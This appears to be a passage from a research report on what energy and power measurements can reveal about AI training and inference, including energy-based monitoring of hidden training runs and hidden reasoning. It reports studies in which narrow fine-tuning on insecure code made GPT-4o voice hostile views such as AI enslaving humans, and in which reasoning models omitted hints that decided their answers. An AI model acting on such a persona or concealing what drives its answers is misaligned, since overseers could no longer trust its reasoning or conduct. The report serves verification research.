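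| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes found, one alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows, but no disguise was designed to beat this check |

Comparing the percentages does not show which method is best, because each study used its own mix of work and disguises. The facility tracker relies on the pauses while cards communicate. A single card never has to wait for others, so the current-probe studies rely on other features, such as the optimiser update. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training on one A100 changed its draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Results on one card, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of whether a facility meter would work.

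Rahman and Tajdari come closest to large-scale training with real chips, but they used only one server. Their near-perfect results on several GPUs are encouraging because communication between chips gave the classifier more information. A frontier run uses thousands of servers with slower links between them, and other jobs may be running in the same building.

The facility results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but could compare it with real facilities only in general terms, because operators keep detailed power records private. The inference model is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from the way serving software schedules requests and have not checked it against measured power. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, which makes detection harder, but its lack of a regular rhythm makes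 detection easier. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to this simulated inference and could be much higher at a site with batch jobs or prefill servers.

Dominion's recording is real and comes from a large site, but it does not include a comparison with inference. Mishra and colleagues used it to find when the pattern of the load changed. Their method calculates a spectrum every half-minute, reduces it to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, and places a boundary wherever two separate descriptions fit the data sufficiently better than one. In a three-hour stretch, it correctly marked the start and end of five bursts of activity between 1 and 7 hertz, with no false boundaries in the quiet periods. A verifier could ask the operator what changed at each boundary, but the boundaries do not identify the work on either side.

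Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated data with external-meter measurements of training on several GPUs, but they do not yet have the hardware.

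## Why training energy does not measure learning

A program can run every step of training but discard each optimiser update after computing it, so the weights never change and the model learns nothing. Kimpson included such runs in the study of an H200's supply current. The check that compares the current with recordings of declared work flagged every window of these runs, just as it flagged training that kept its updates.

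The power pattern that identifies training therefore comes from the arithmetic and memory traffic, and it appears whether or not the model learns anything. A classifier trained to separate runs that keep their updates from runs that discard them might still find a small difference in their power records.

The experiment also did not test total energy, because the current probe cannot measure it. Any difference would probably be tiny. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights. If each weight uses 16 bits, and writing a bit to memory takes about as much energy as fetching one (5 picojoules), skipping the final write of the new weights would save about 0.013 joules per step. A card drawing 600 watts uses that much in 22 microseconds. An operator could also write the new weights and then restore the old ones, which would take slightly more energy than real training.

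### The same training for a quarter of the energy

When a model does learn, the energy depends heavily on how the operator runs the training. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained an image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s. Both runs used the same network and went through the same 50,000 small pictures 200 times. Only the batch size differed:

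| | Batches of 512 pictures | Batches of 4,096 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 26 h 45 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Average GPU utilisation | 36% | 77% |
| Average power (energy divided by duration) | 4.6 kW | 5.7 kW |
| Energy | 123 kWh | 30 kWh |

The larger batch raised the server's power by about 1 kilowatt but cut the energy by a factor of four, because the run finished much sooner. The server draws 1.86 kilowatts when idle, so idle power accounts for about 50 kilowatt-hours of the long run's energy and 10 of the short run's.

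Each run processed ten million pictures, so the amount of arithmetic was about the same. The run with larger batches updated the weights only about an eighth as often, which can produce a better or worse classifier. The runs therefore differed fourfold in the energy used for the same amount of training, but not necessarily for the same amount of learning.

### Four ways to measure learning

To compare energy with learning, an auditor first has to decide what to count as learning. The most common measure is the fall in held-out loss, the model's average error on text that it did not train on. For a language model, this loss is

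ℓ = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece of text, based on everything before it. If the pieces are bytes, the unit is bits per byte. A model that gives every correct byte a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per byte.

Loss is closely related to compression. A sender and a receiver who share the model can transmit a text in about ℓ bits per byte, so a better model makes the message shorter. If the receiver doesn't yet have the model, the full description of a text X also includes a description of the model M:

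total length = L(M) + L(X|M)

Here L(M) is the length of the model's description, and L(X|M) is the length of the text once the receiver has the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity corresponds to L(M) for the model that makes L(M) + L(X|M) shortest. Random noise has almost no epiplexity, because no model shortens it.

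An auditor could also measure the information stored in the weights, or the change in capability, such as a higher score on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Each measure requires some access to the model:

| Measure | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Fall in held-out loss | The model's probabilities for text it has not trained on |
| Shorter compressed description | The same probabilities, and a way to encode the model |
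| Information stored in the weights | The weights, or a test in which the auditor knows what there was to learn |
| Change in capability | The model's answers before and after training |

Measures of learning can give opposite results for the same training run. Memorising random tokens stores information in the weights but cannot lower the loss on new random tokens. A large gain in capability can also require very little stored information. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compresses what a 4-billion-parameter model learned in one stage of training into a few kilobytes. Because a file that small cannot hold the answers to some 500,000 training questions, the researchers could prove a minimum accuracy on new questions of the same kind. Depending on the subject, this minimum was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy.

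### Two runs with equal energy

Repeating data is a simple way to use the same energy and learn less. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained language models either once on fresh text or several times on a smaller amount, while keeping the total number of tokens the same. The repeated runs ended with a higher held-out loss, and the excess in bits per byte closely followed

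ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) N / U.

R is the number of passes over the data, N the number of parameters, and U the number of different tokens. Repetition therefore does more harm when there are more passes and when the model is large relative to the data.

The largest model in this experiment had about 425 million parameters, 361 million of them outside the table that converts tokens into numbers. Run A trains it on 7.2 billion fresh tokens. Run B makes 16 passes over 451 million tokens, for the same total. At six operations per token for each of the 361 million parameters, each run takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 2 picojoules per operation, the chips use 8.7 kilowatt-hours in either run.

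Suppose the loss on fresh data follows a power law, ℓ = 0.7 + 0.3 × (D / 7.2 billion)^−0.2, where D is the number of tokens processed. This curve is invented for the example, but Chai and Xiong's formula then gives the loss with repeated data. Each row treats the run as if the operator had planned to stop there:

| Tokens processed | Energy | Loss on fresh data (run A) | Loss on repeated data (run B) |
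|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 billion | 0.5 kWh | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.2 kWh | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 3.6 billion | 4.3 kWh | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 7.2 billion | 8.7 kWh | 1.00 | 1.34 |

By the end, Run B has used sixteen times as much energy as it had after its first pass, but its loss is higher. In the actual experiments, models that made 16 passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter also ended with a higher loss than the shortest comparison run on fresh data. The operations are the same in both runs, so an auditor could not use the energy or the rhythm of the power draw to distinguish them.

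Repeating training data a few times does hardly any harm. In Chai and Xiong's tests, a token in the second pass was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that about four passes do almost no harm, and that further passes bring meaningful gains up to about 16 and none beyond about 40. The limit varies with the material. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on different sources, 16 passes over code left the loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while 16 passes over books did not raise it.

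Runs with the same number of passes over the data can still end with different losses. Chai and Xiong compared runs with the same model size, data and number of repeats, but some runs repeated each portion of the data many times in a row before moving on. This raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly removed the gap between the loss on familiar and unfamiliar text, which people often use as a sign of memorisation, so the worse model could have appeared to have memorised less.

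Their models were small by current standards, and they trained them without techniques such as weight decay, which makes repetition less harmful. Repetition can also work better than new data at a later stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model learns from long worked solutions, repeating the same examples helps more than adding new ones.

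### How many bits reinforcement learning provides

The training method makes an even larger difference to how much information a model receives. In pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a huge body of text and gets a correction every time. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a whole task, and a reward at the end shows whether it succeeded. Each attempt is called an episode.

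The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each pretraining token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit per episode, and an episode of reasoning can be 10,000 tokens long. The same number of tokens would provide about 30,000 bits in pretraining. For the longest tasks, with perhaps a million tokens per episode, pretraining would provide millions of times as much information per token.

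The reward carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it carries only 0.08. The model can learn no more than this from the reward, and may learn less.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to actual runs. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, could provide at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards. The researchers predicted that a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed, could hold this little information. In their tests, even the smallest adapters learned as well from reinforcement learning as the full model did.

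In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with 8 billion parameters by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model then solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, so the amount of information written into the weights can vary widely for the same capability. Training fewer weights doesn't reduce the energy proportionally, because each attempt at a problem during training still runs the whole model.

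Counting bits can make RL look less effective than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that the few bits from the reward all concern the task, while most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task. RL can work this way only if pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs.

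Sometimes the operator can obtain the same gain with far less energy. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters to imitate models that had already been through RL. With only 100 problems, the adapters matched the accuracy of those models on two mathematics tests. A meter on the computer that trained an adapter would not record the energy used to train the model that the adapter imitated.

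The essay *bits per sample* expresses the efficiency of training as a product, bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample. Adding the efficiency of the hardware gives

bits per joule = FLOPs per joule × samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

Chip measurements can narrow down the FLOPs per joule. The other two factors depend on the training method, and their product can differ by a factor of thousands or millions between pretraining and RL.

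### A small run with broad effects

A change that matters for safety may take very little energy. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on a small, specialised dataset of 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers.

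The researchers also found the effect in an open model with 32 billion parameters, whose training energy can be estimated. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, one pass through all 6,000 examples takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 2 picojoules per operation, the pass uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours. Even if real hardware used ten times as much, it would be less than a ten-millionth of the 310 gigawatt-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, too little for a meter on a large site to detect.

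A similar run on secure code, which would use about the same energy, did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. More computation did not necessarily strengthen the effect. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the probability of choosing a harmful answer levelled off when training continued beyond one pass through the data.

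*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a reason such a small run can have such a wide effect. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model as it played a reckless speaker and a cautious one, and found a pattern shared across four unrelated topics. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened something the model had already learned, in which case the energy used to learn it was part of pretraining.

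These results come from one model, whose answers showed no contrast between flawed code and the same code presented for teaching. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single percentage hides different kinds of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

### Bits per joule

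Takahashi and Hayashi define efficiency as η = ΔI / E, the information a system has newly stored divided by the measured energy. They insist that anyone who reports this ratio should state the accounting boundary, meaning which energy use counts. For a computer, the boundary may or may not include cooling and power-supply losses. It must include the energy used to prepare blank memory if the result is to be compared with the Landauer bound. Leaving out the energy used to train a teacher model would inflate the ratio far more than leaving out any of these.

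The Landauer bound concerns heat, whereas a meter measures all the energy that enters. Takahashi and Hayashi relate the two by

E = Q + ΔU + W + ΔE_store,

where Q is the heat released, ΔU the change in the system's internal energy, W the work it does on things outside the boundary, and ΔE_store the energy it has stored, for example in a battery. In a data centre over several months, nearly all the energy becomes heat, so the denominator is fairly easy to measure.

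The numerator is much harder. When an experimenter has chosen the hidden structure Z, the data at least set a ceiling, because a system that learns only from them cannot learn more about Z than they contain. Further passes over the same data use more energy without raising the ceiling. Ordinary text has no agreed Z, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest using the compression gain on a fixed test text instead:

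G = n(ℓ₀ − ℓ)

Here n is the length of the text, ℓ is the model's loss and ℓ₀ is the loss of a simple reference model. Suppose the test text is a billion bytes long and ℓ₀ is 2 bits per byte. In the two-run example, run A gains a billion bits from 31 million joules, or 32 bits per joule, and run B gains 21 bits per joule. If either run had stopped after 0.45 billion tokens, it would have gained about 400 bits per joule. A test text twice as long would double all of these bits-per-joule figures.

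An auditor therefore cannot calculate how much a model learned by multiplying the meter reading by a standard number of bits per joule. To find the ratio for a particular run, the auditor must calculate the loss from the probabilities the model assigns to the test text. Someone who sees only the model's written answers can still test its capability. In either case, the evidence of learning comes from the model's output, and the energy reading shows only how efficiently the model learned.

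### Predicting loss from energy

Energy becomes much more informative if the auditor already knows how the operator trains its models. Within one training recipe, loss tends to fall smoothly as computation increases, a regularity called a scaling law. Takahashi and Hayashi write it as

ℓ(C) = ℓ_∞ + a C^−α,

where C is the number of operations, ℓ_∞ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and α are constants fitted to earlier runs. If the energy is proportional to C, the auditor can estimate C from the meter and read the expected loss off the curve.

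Large errors in the number of operations change this estimate only slightly, because the curve is so flat. In the two-run example, α is 0.2. If each operation in run A had taken twice as much energy as the auditor assumed, only half as many would have run, and the loss would be 1.04 instead of 1.00. Even if the auditor overestimated the operations by a factor of 25, about the range for an A100 when the number format is unknown, the loss would be 1.27, still below run B's 1.34. In this example, an unknown number of repeats therefore matters more than all the uncertainty about the hardware.

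The flatness also means the model learns less from each additional joule. The gain per joule falls in proportion to C^−(α+1). When α is 0.2, doubling the computation divides the gain per joule by 2.3.

The curve applies only under the conditions used to fit it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the standard law assumes the model sees each token once. Researchers have extended the law by counting each repetition of a token for less, so that the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling. Under that rule, extra passes could never make a model worse than a single pass, but they did in about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare. Adding a separate penalty for repetition cut the typical error of the fit from 13% to 3%.

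To use a scaling law in this way, the auditor has to know a great deal about the run:

| What the auditor must know | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Energy per operation, and the overhead | The energy does not give the number of operations |
| The starting weights | The model may have arrived already trained |
| The training method | Pretraining and RL provide very different amounts of information per token |
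| The size of the model and the number of tokens | The same number of operations could train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot |
| The source, repetition and order of the data | Runs with the same energy can end with very different losses |
| The training settings, and whether the run kept its updates | The energy may have produced little learning or none |
| Results from earlier runs with the same recipe | The auditor has no curve to read the loss from |

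Most of this would have to come from the operator's records, which the auditor would need to verify. An auditor with that much access could probably test the finished model directly, but the energy estimate would still be useful as a cross-check. Suppose the auditor predicts a loss of 1.00 from the declared recipe and the metered energy, but measures 0.90 when testing the model. On the example's curve, the lower loss would require 7.6 times as many operations as the operator declared. The auditor would then have good reason to ask whether the operator had also trained the model elsewhere, started from better weights or used a better recipe than the one it disclosed.

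## What inference energy says about deliberation

Many language models have a reasoning mode, which lets operators switch the model's written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The same model can therefore use very different amounts of electricity to answer the same question.

Energy measurements can provide direct evidence of deliberation only in the narrow sense of the computation a model performs before it answers. Useful reasoning is the part of that computation that improves the answer. A model can also compute a great deal without updating its beliefs. For example, it might give the correct answer a probability of 95%, write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and still give it 95%.

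### Adapting to a prompt with fixed weights

A model can follow rules that first appear in its prompt. If the prompt includes the rule that a red card means "go" in an invented game, the model can apply it a few lines later. For every token the model processes, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them temporarily in the key-value cache. When the model produces the next token, each layer compares another list of numbers, the query, with all the keys and mixes the values according to how well their keys match the query. A different prompt therefore produces different probabilities from the same weights, and this change is a temporary belief update.

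When a request ends, the server may overwrite its part of the cache with data from other requests at any time, according to *Kalypso* (2026), a paper on database queries that use language models. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports cache sizes that work out at about 2 million bits per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. If the contents were completely random, erasing them would release at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per token at 300 kelvin.

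But the cache uses the same amount of space for every token. A thousand repetitions of one word take up as much space as a thousand different words of the same length in tokens. Even a perfect count of the overwritten cells would measure only the length of the text, not how much the text changed the model's probabilities.

### The energy of one request

The energy of a request has three parts:

E = E_prefill + n × e + E_idle

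E_prefill is the energy needed to process the prompt, n is the number of generated tokens, and e is the average energy per generated token. E_idle is the request's share of the energy the machine uses while idle.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, measured the first two parts on an H100 that served one request at a time. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model running in 32-bit arithmetic, 10,000 conversations that ended with the user saying "thank you". For a prompt of s tokens, their fitted formulas, converted to joules, are

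prefill = 0.218 s + 18

decode = 7.67 n + 0.00103 s n − 17.

Generating a token takes about 35 times as much energy as reading one. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, reading the prompt (prefill) takes 236 joules and generating the reply (decode) takes 1,723, for a total of about 1,960 joules, or 0.54 watt-hours.

These figures include the energy the chip would have used if it had been idle for the duration of the request. Measurements in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* imply that an idle H100 with a model loaded draws roughly 150 watts. The request lasts about 5.6 seconds by Delavande and colleagues' timings, so the chip would have used around 840 of the 1,960 joules even without the request. If the chip then sits idle for ten seconds before its next request, it uses about 1,500 more joules, and the auditor needs a rule for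 dividing them among requests.

An auditor who knew everything except the length of the reply could calculate from the total energy that the reply was 200 tokens long. If the auditor didn't know the prompt's length either, the estimate would be less certain, because a reply of about 255 tokens to a very short prompt would take the same energy.

Other machines need other values of e. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found 1.72 joules per generated token on an A100, after subtracting idle power. The value also rises during a long reply. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, attribute this to the cache: each new token adds a key and a value that every later token has to read. If the k-th generated token takes a + b(s + k) joules, then n tokens take about

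an + bsn + bn²/2.

Because of the last term, doubling a reply's length more than doubles the energy it takes. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* reports that, in one test with 16 simultaneous requests on an H200, energy use averaged 0.34 joules per token for 128-token replies and 1.6 joules per token for 8,192-token replies.

### Reasoning mode on and off

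The cleanest comparison of reasoning modes keeps the model, the machine and the questions the same. Luo and colleagues made one with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on their server with two Blackwell GPUs. The model solved one problem at a time from two sets: AIME, an American school competition, and MATH-500, which is easier. The energy figures cover the whole server:

| Problems | Reasoning mode | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem | Energy per token |
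|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | On | 10,506 | 313.2 kJ | 29.80 J |
| AIME | Off | 5,991 | 178.2 kJ | 29.75 J |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 53.6 kJ | 29.76 J |
| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 44.2 kJ | 29.68 J |

On AIME, reasoning mode raised token count by 75% and energy use by 76%, so nearly all of the extra energy came from longer output. With reasoning mode off, the model still wrote almost 6,000 tokens per problem, presumably because it worked through the problem in its answer. The setting therefore does not separate runs with deliberation from runs without it.

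On a busy server, longer outputs also take more energy per token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning modes in 44 pairs of tests across seven sets of tasks, using the same weights and hardware within each pair. Reasoning multiplied GPU energy by 3.7 on average. In separate runs with very long outputs, tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as tokens near the beginning. As each request's cache grew, the server had room for fewer requests at once, but its GPUs drew almost as much power as before.

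Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that Qwen 3 32B, running on a B200, used 95 joules per reply in ordinary conversation and 2,192 joules per reply when it solved problems with reasoning on. The energy per reply was 23 times as high because the model generated 11 times as many tokens and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. With the same number of requests running at once, the energy per token was 1.5 times as high, and the rest of the increase came from the server having room for fewer requests at once. The tasks differed as well as the mode, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

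Output length is a much weaker guide to energy use when the models differ. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by generated tokens put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. With reasoning off, two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

### Other reasons for a high or low reading

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, but batching lets it use one reading for many users at once. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 to 16 requests a second, GPU power rose from 662 to 802 watts, but the server's energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. The same reply can therefore take about a third as much energy when many other people are using the service.

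Each token in a prompt attends to the tokens before it, so the energy needed to read a prompt grows faster than its length. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, confirmed this for prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, fitting the energy with a linear and a quadratic term. Software agents often send prompts this long because they resend the task's history at every step. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that an agent request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

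**Stored prompts.** If many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can keep that part of the cache and avoid processing the text again. For requests with a shared opening of 8,192 tokens, Shewale and colleagues measured 443 joules per request without this reuse and 337 with it. An identical request can therefore use about a quarter less energy if the server has recently processed the same opening. Reuse leaves the energy of generation largely unchanged, since the server still has to read the stored keys and values for every new token. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that reuse removes 93% of the prefill energy of an agent request, but that the request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

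**Number format.** Yang and Armour found that 8-bit weights cut GPU energy by about 27% compared with 16-bit ones, while the median score fell by only 0.15 points. The saving depends on the load. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used 13–56% more energy when handling 8 to 16 requests at a time, partly because converting between formats takes extra operations.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the conventional 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Sharing a chip among users initially saves less energy with these models, because different users' tokens use different experts and the chip has to read the weights of each one.

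An agent may use tools to run programs, search the web or call another model. Luo and colleagues' coding agent used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same model on a busy chat server, partly because the agent's server kept drawing power while its programs ran. If a tool runs on another machine, a local meter doesn't measure the energy it uses. An agent could pass the hardest part of a problem to another company's model and use very little electricity on site.

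### Speculative decoding and predictable text

Speculative decoding saves energy by guessing ahead. A small, cheap program called a drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model accepts tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) notes that the standard method leaves the probabilities of the main model's outputs unchanged. If the drafter proposes γ tokens and each has an independent chance α of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

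(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With four proposed tokens, this comes to 3.4 when α is 0.8 and 1.9 when α is 0.5. Text that the drafter can predict well needs fewer passes of the large model.

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured the effect on an H100 with short programming tasks. For each model, the table gives the joules per generated token with and without the drafter that saved the most energy:

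| Model | One request | One request, with drafter | 64 requests | 64 requests, with drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it | 12.65 | 2.91 | 0.521 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.10 | 1.23 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.192 | 0.104 |

The highest and lowest energy figures for gemma-4-31B-it differ by a factor of 50, entirely because of how the operator runs the model. Switching on reasoning mode has a far smaller effect on average.

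How much energy a drafter saves depends on the text. One drafter for Qwen3-Coder had 5.9 tokens accepted per pass on code but only 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation. With 64 requests at a time, it cut energy use by 51% on code but increased it on conversation. Ma and colleagues also tested three models on news in English and Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. Drafters had only 66–84% as many tokens accepted per pass in Romansh as in English.

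Speculative decoding is the only one of these factors that depends directly on how predictable the text is. Mixture-of-experts routing depends on which experts process each token, and stored prompts depend on exact repetition. Surprising tokens use more energy under speculative decoding because the drafter's guesses fail more often, but an auditor can't assume that high energy use means the main model found the text hard to predict. A Romansh sentence can use more energy than an English one because the drafter was trained on little Romansh, even if the main model predicts both equally well.

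### Whether longer reasoning is better reasoning

Longer reasoning often improves answers, but the gain per joule varies enormously. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* reports tests on an H100 that limited models to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The table compares the shortest and longest limits on MATH-500 and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

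| Model and questions | Correct answers | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 26.0% → 68.8% | 317 → 2,351 J |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.0% → 94.0% | 273 → 1,170 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 5.6% → 13.4% | 761 → 2,805 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 28.0% → 78.3% | 759 → 2,277 J |

Tripling the energy raised one model's score on the science questions by 50 points, while quadrupling it raised the other's by 4. Some of the extra reasoning was nearly redundant. Raising Qwen3-8B's token limit from 256 to 1,024 on these questions increased its energy use by 23% and its score by 0.3 points.

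In Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, reasoning raised the median score by 4.5 points, but 8 pairs, all Qwen models, scored lower with it on. The largest losses may have come from the limit on output length, which cut off 25–62% of those models' replies. Raising the limit beyond 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on AIME for each of the four models that Yang and Armour retested. For the last doubling of the limit, however, one model used 1 watt-hour per extra point and another used 239.

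Long reasoning can also be a sign of difficulty. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the average output length of 15 models on a broad test of knowledge, and every model wrote more on average when its answer was wrong. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, averaged 1,538 tokens for wrong answers and 1,050 for right ones. Hard questions may cause both the extra length and the errors. An auditor who took high energy use as a sign of careful thought would, on this test, tend to judge wrong answers more carefully considered than right ones.

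The written steps may also leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are now old, and the rest of their reasoning may still have affected their answers. Still, the results show that even a complete transcript can omit a decisive influence, and a power reading contains much less information.

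### One request on a dedicated machine

A meter is most useful when the verifier controls the conditions. Suppose a machine handles one request at a time, and the verifier knows the model, the number format, the software and the prompt. The machine does not draft tokens, reuse stored prompts or call outside tools. In the earlier example, a reading of 1,960 joules with a 5% error would mean the output was roughly 190 to 210 tokens long.

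Energy measurements could reveal reasoning that the operator does not show. If the energy used implied about 200 tokens and the visible reply had only 50, the verifier could infer that the model had generated about 150 others. The verifier could also check whether an operator had kept to a declared limit on reasoning, or whether two requests with the same prompt had used similar amounts of computation. An operator could produce a misleading reading by secretly running a different model or running the same model twice, so the verifier would need separate evidence of what was running.

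The verifier needs access to the model's probabilities to find out whether the hidden tokens changed the model's belief. The verifier can, for example, stop the reasoning at several points, ask for an answer each time and record the probability of each option. If the probability of the final answer rises from 50% to 90%, the reasoning has shifted the belief, but if it stays at 90%, the same number of tokens has used about the same energy without shifting the belief. Removing or altering parts of the reasoning would help to test which parts mattered.

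### A request to a shared service

On a shared server, the meter records the combined energy of many requests, and there is no simple way to divide it among them. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) define a request's fair share as the energy it adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined. To calculate this for a group of eight, they ran and measured all 255 possible combinations of the requests. Dividing the energy by token count assigned roughly a quarter of it to the wrong requests, partly because this method treats reading a token as if it took as much energy as generating one.

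They also fitted a formula that estimates the shares without the extra runs. For requests that arrive at different times, it cut the misallocated energy from about 23% to 9%. But the formula needs each request's prompt and output token counts, which come from the operator's server. A verifier can rely on the shares only by trusting those counts, which already show how much the model wrote.

Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot measure how much power it draws. Krupp and colleagues estimate the energy by timing the service's replies and finding a machine of their own with similar timings. This estimate may help assess environmental impact, but it gives no independent evidence about deliberation, because they derive it from the response time and the number of tokens.

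For a shared service, then, a meter can support claims about totals, such as the energy used in a day, and about the average energy per token if the operator's logs are sound. A high total does not show that the service was answering users, because the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning take the same kind of computation as ordinary inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating such attempts took 87% of the energy used in the additional training that turned Olmo 3 32B, an open model, into its reasoning version.
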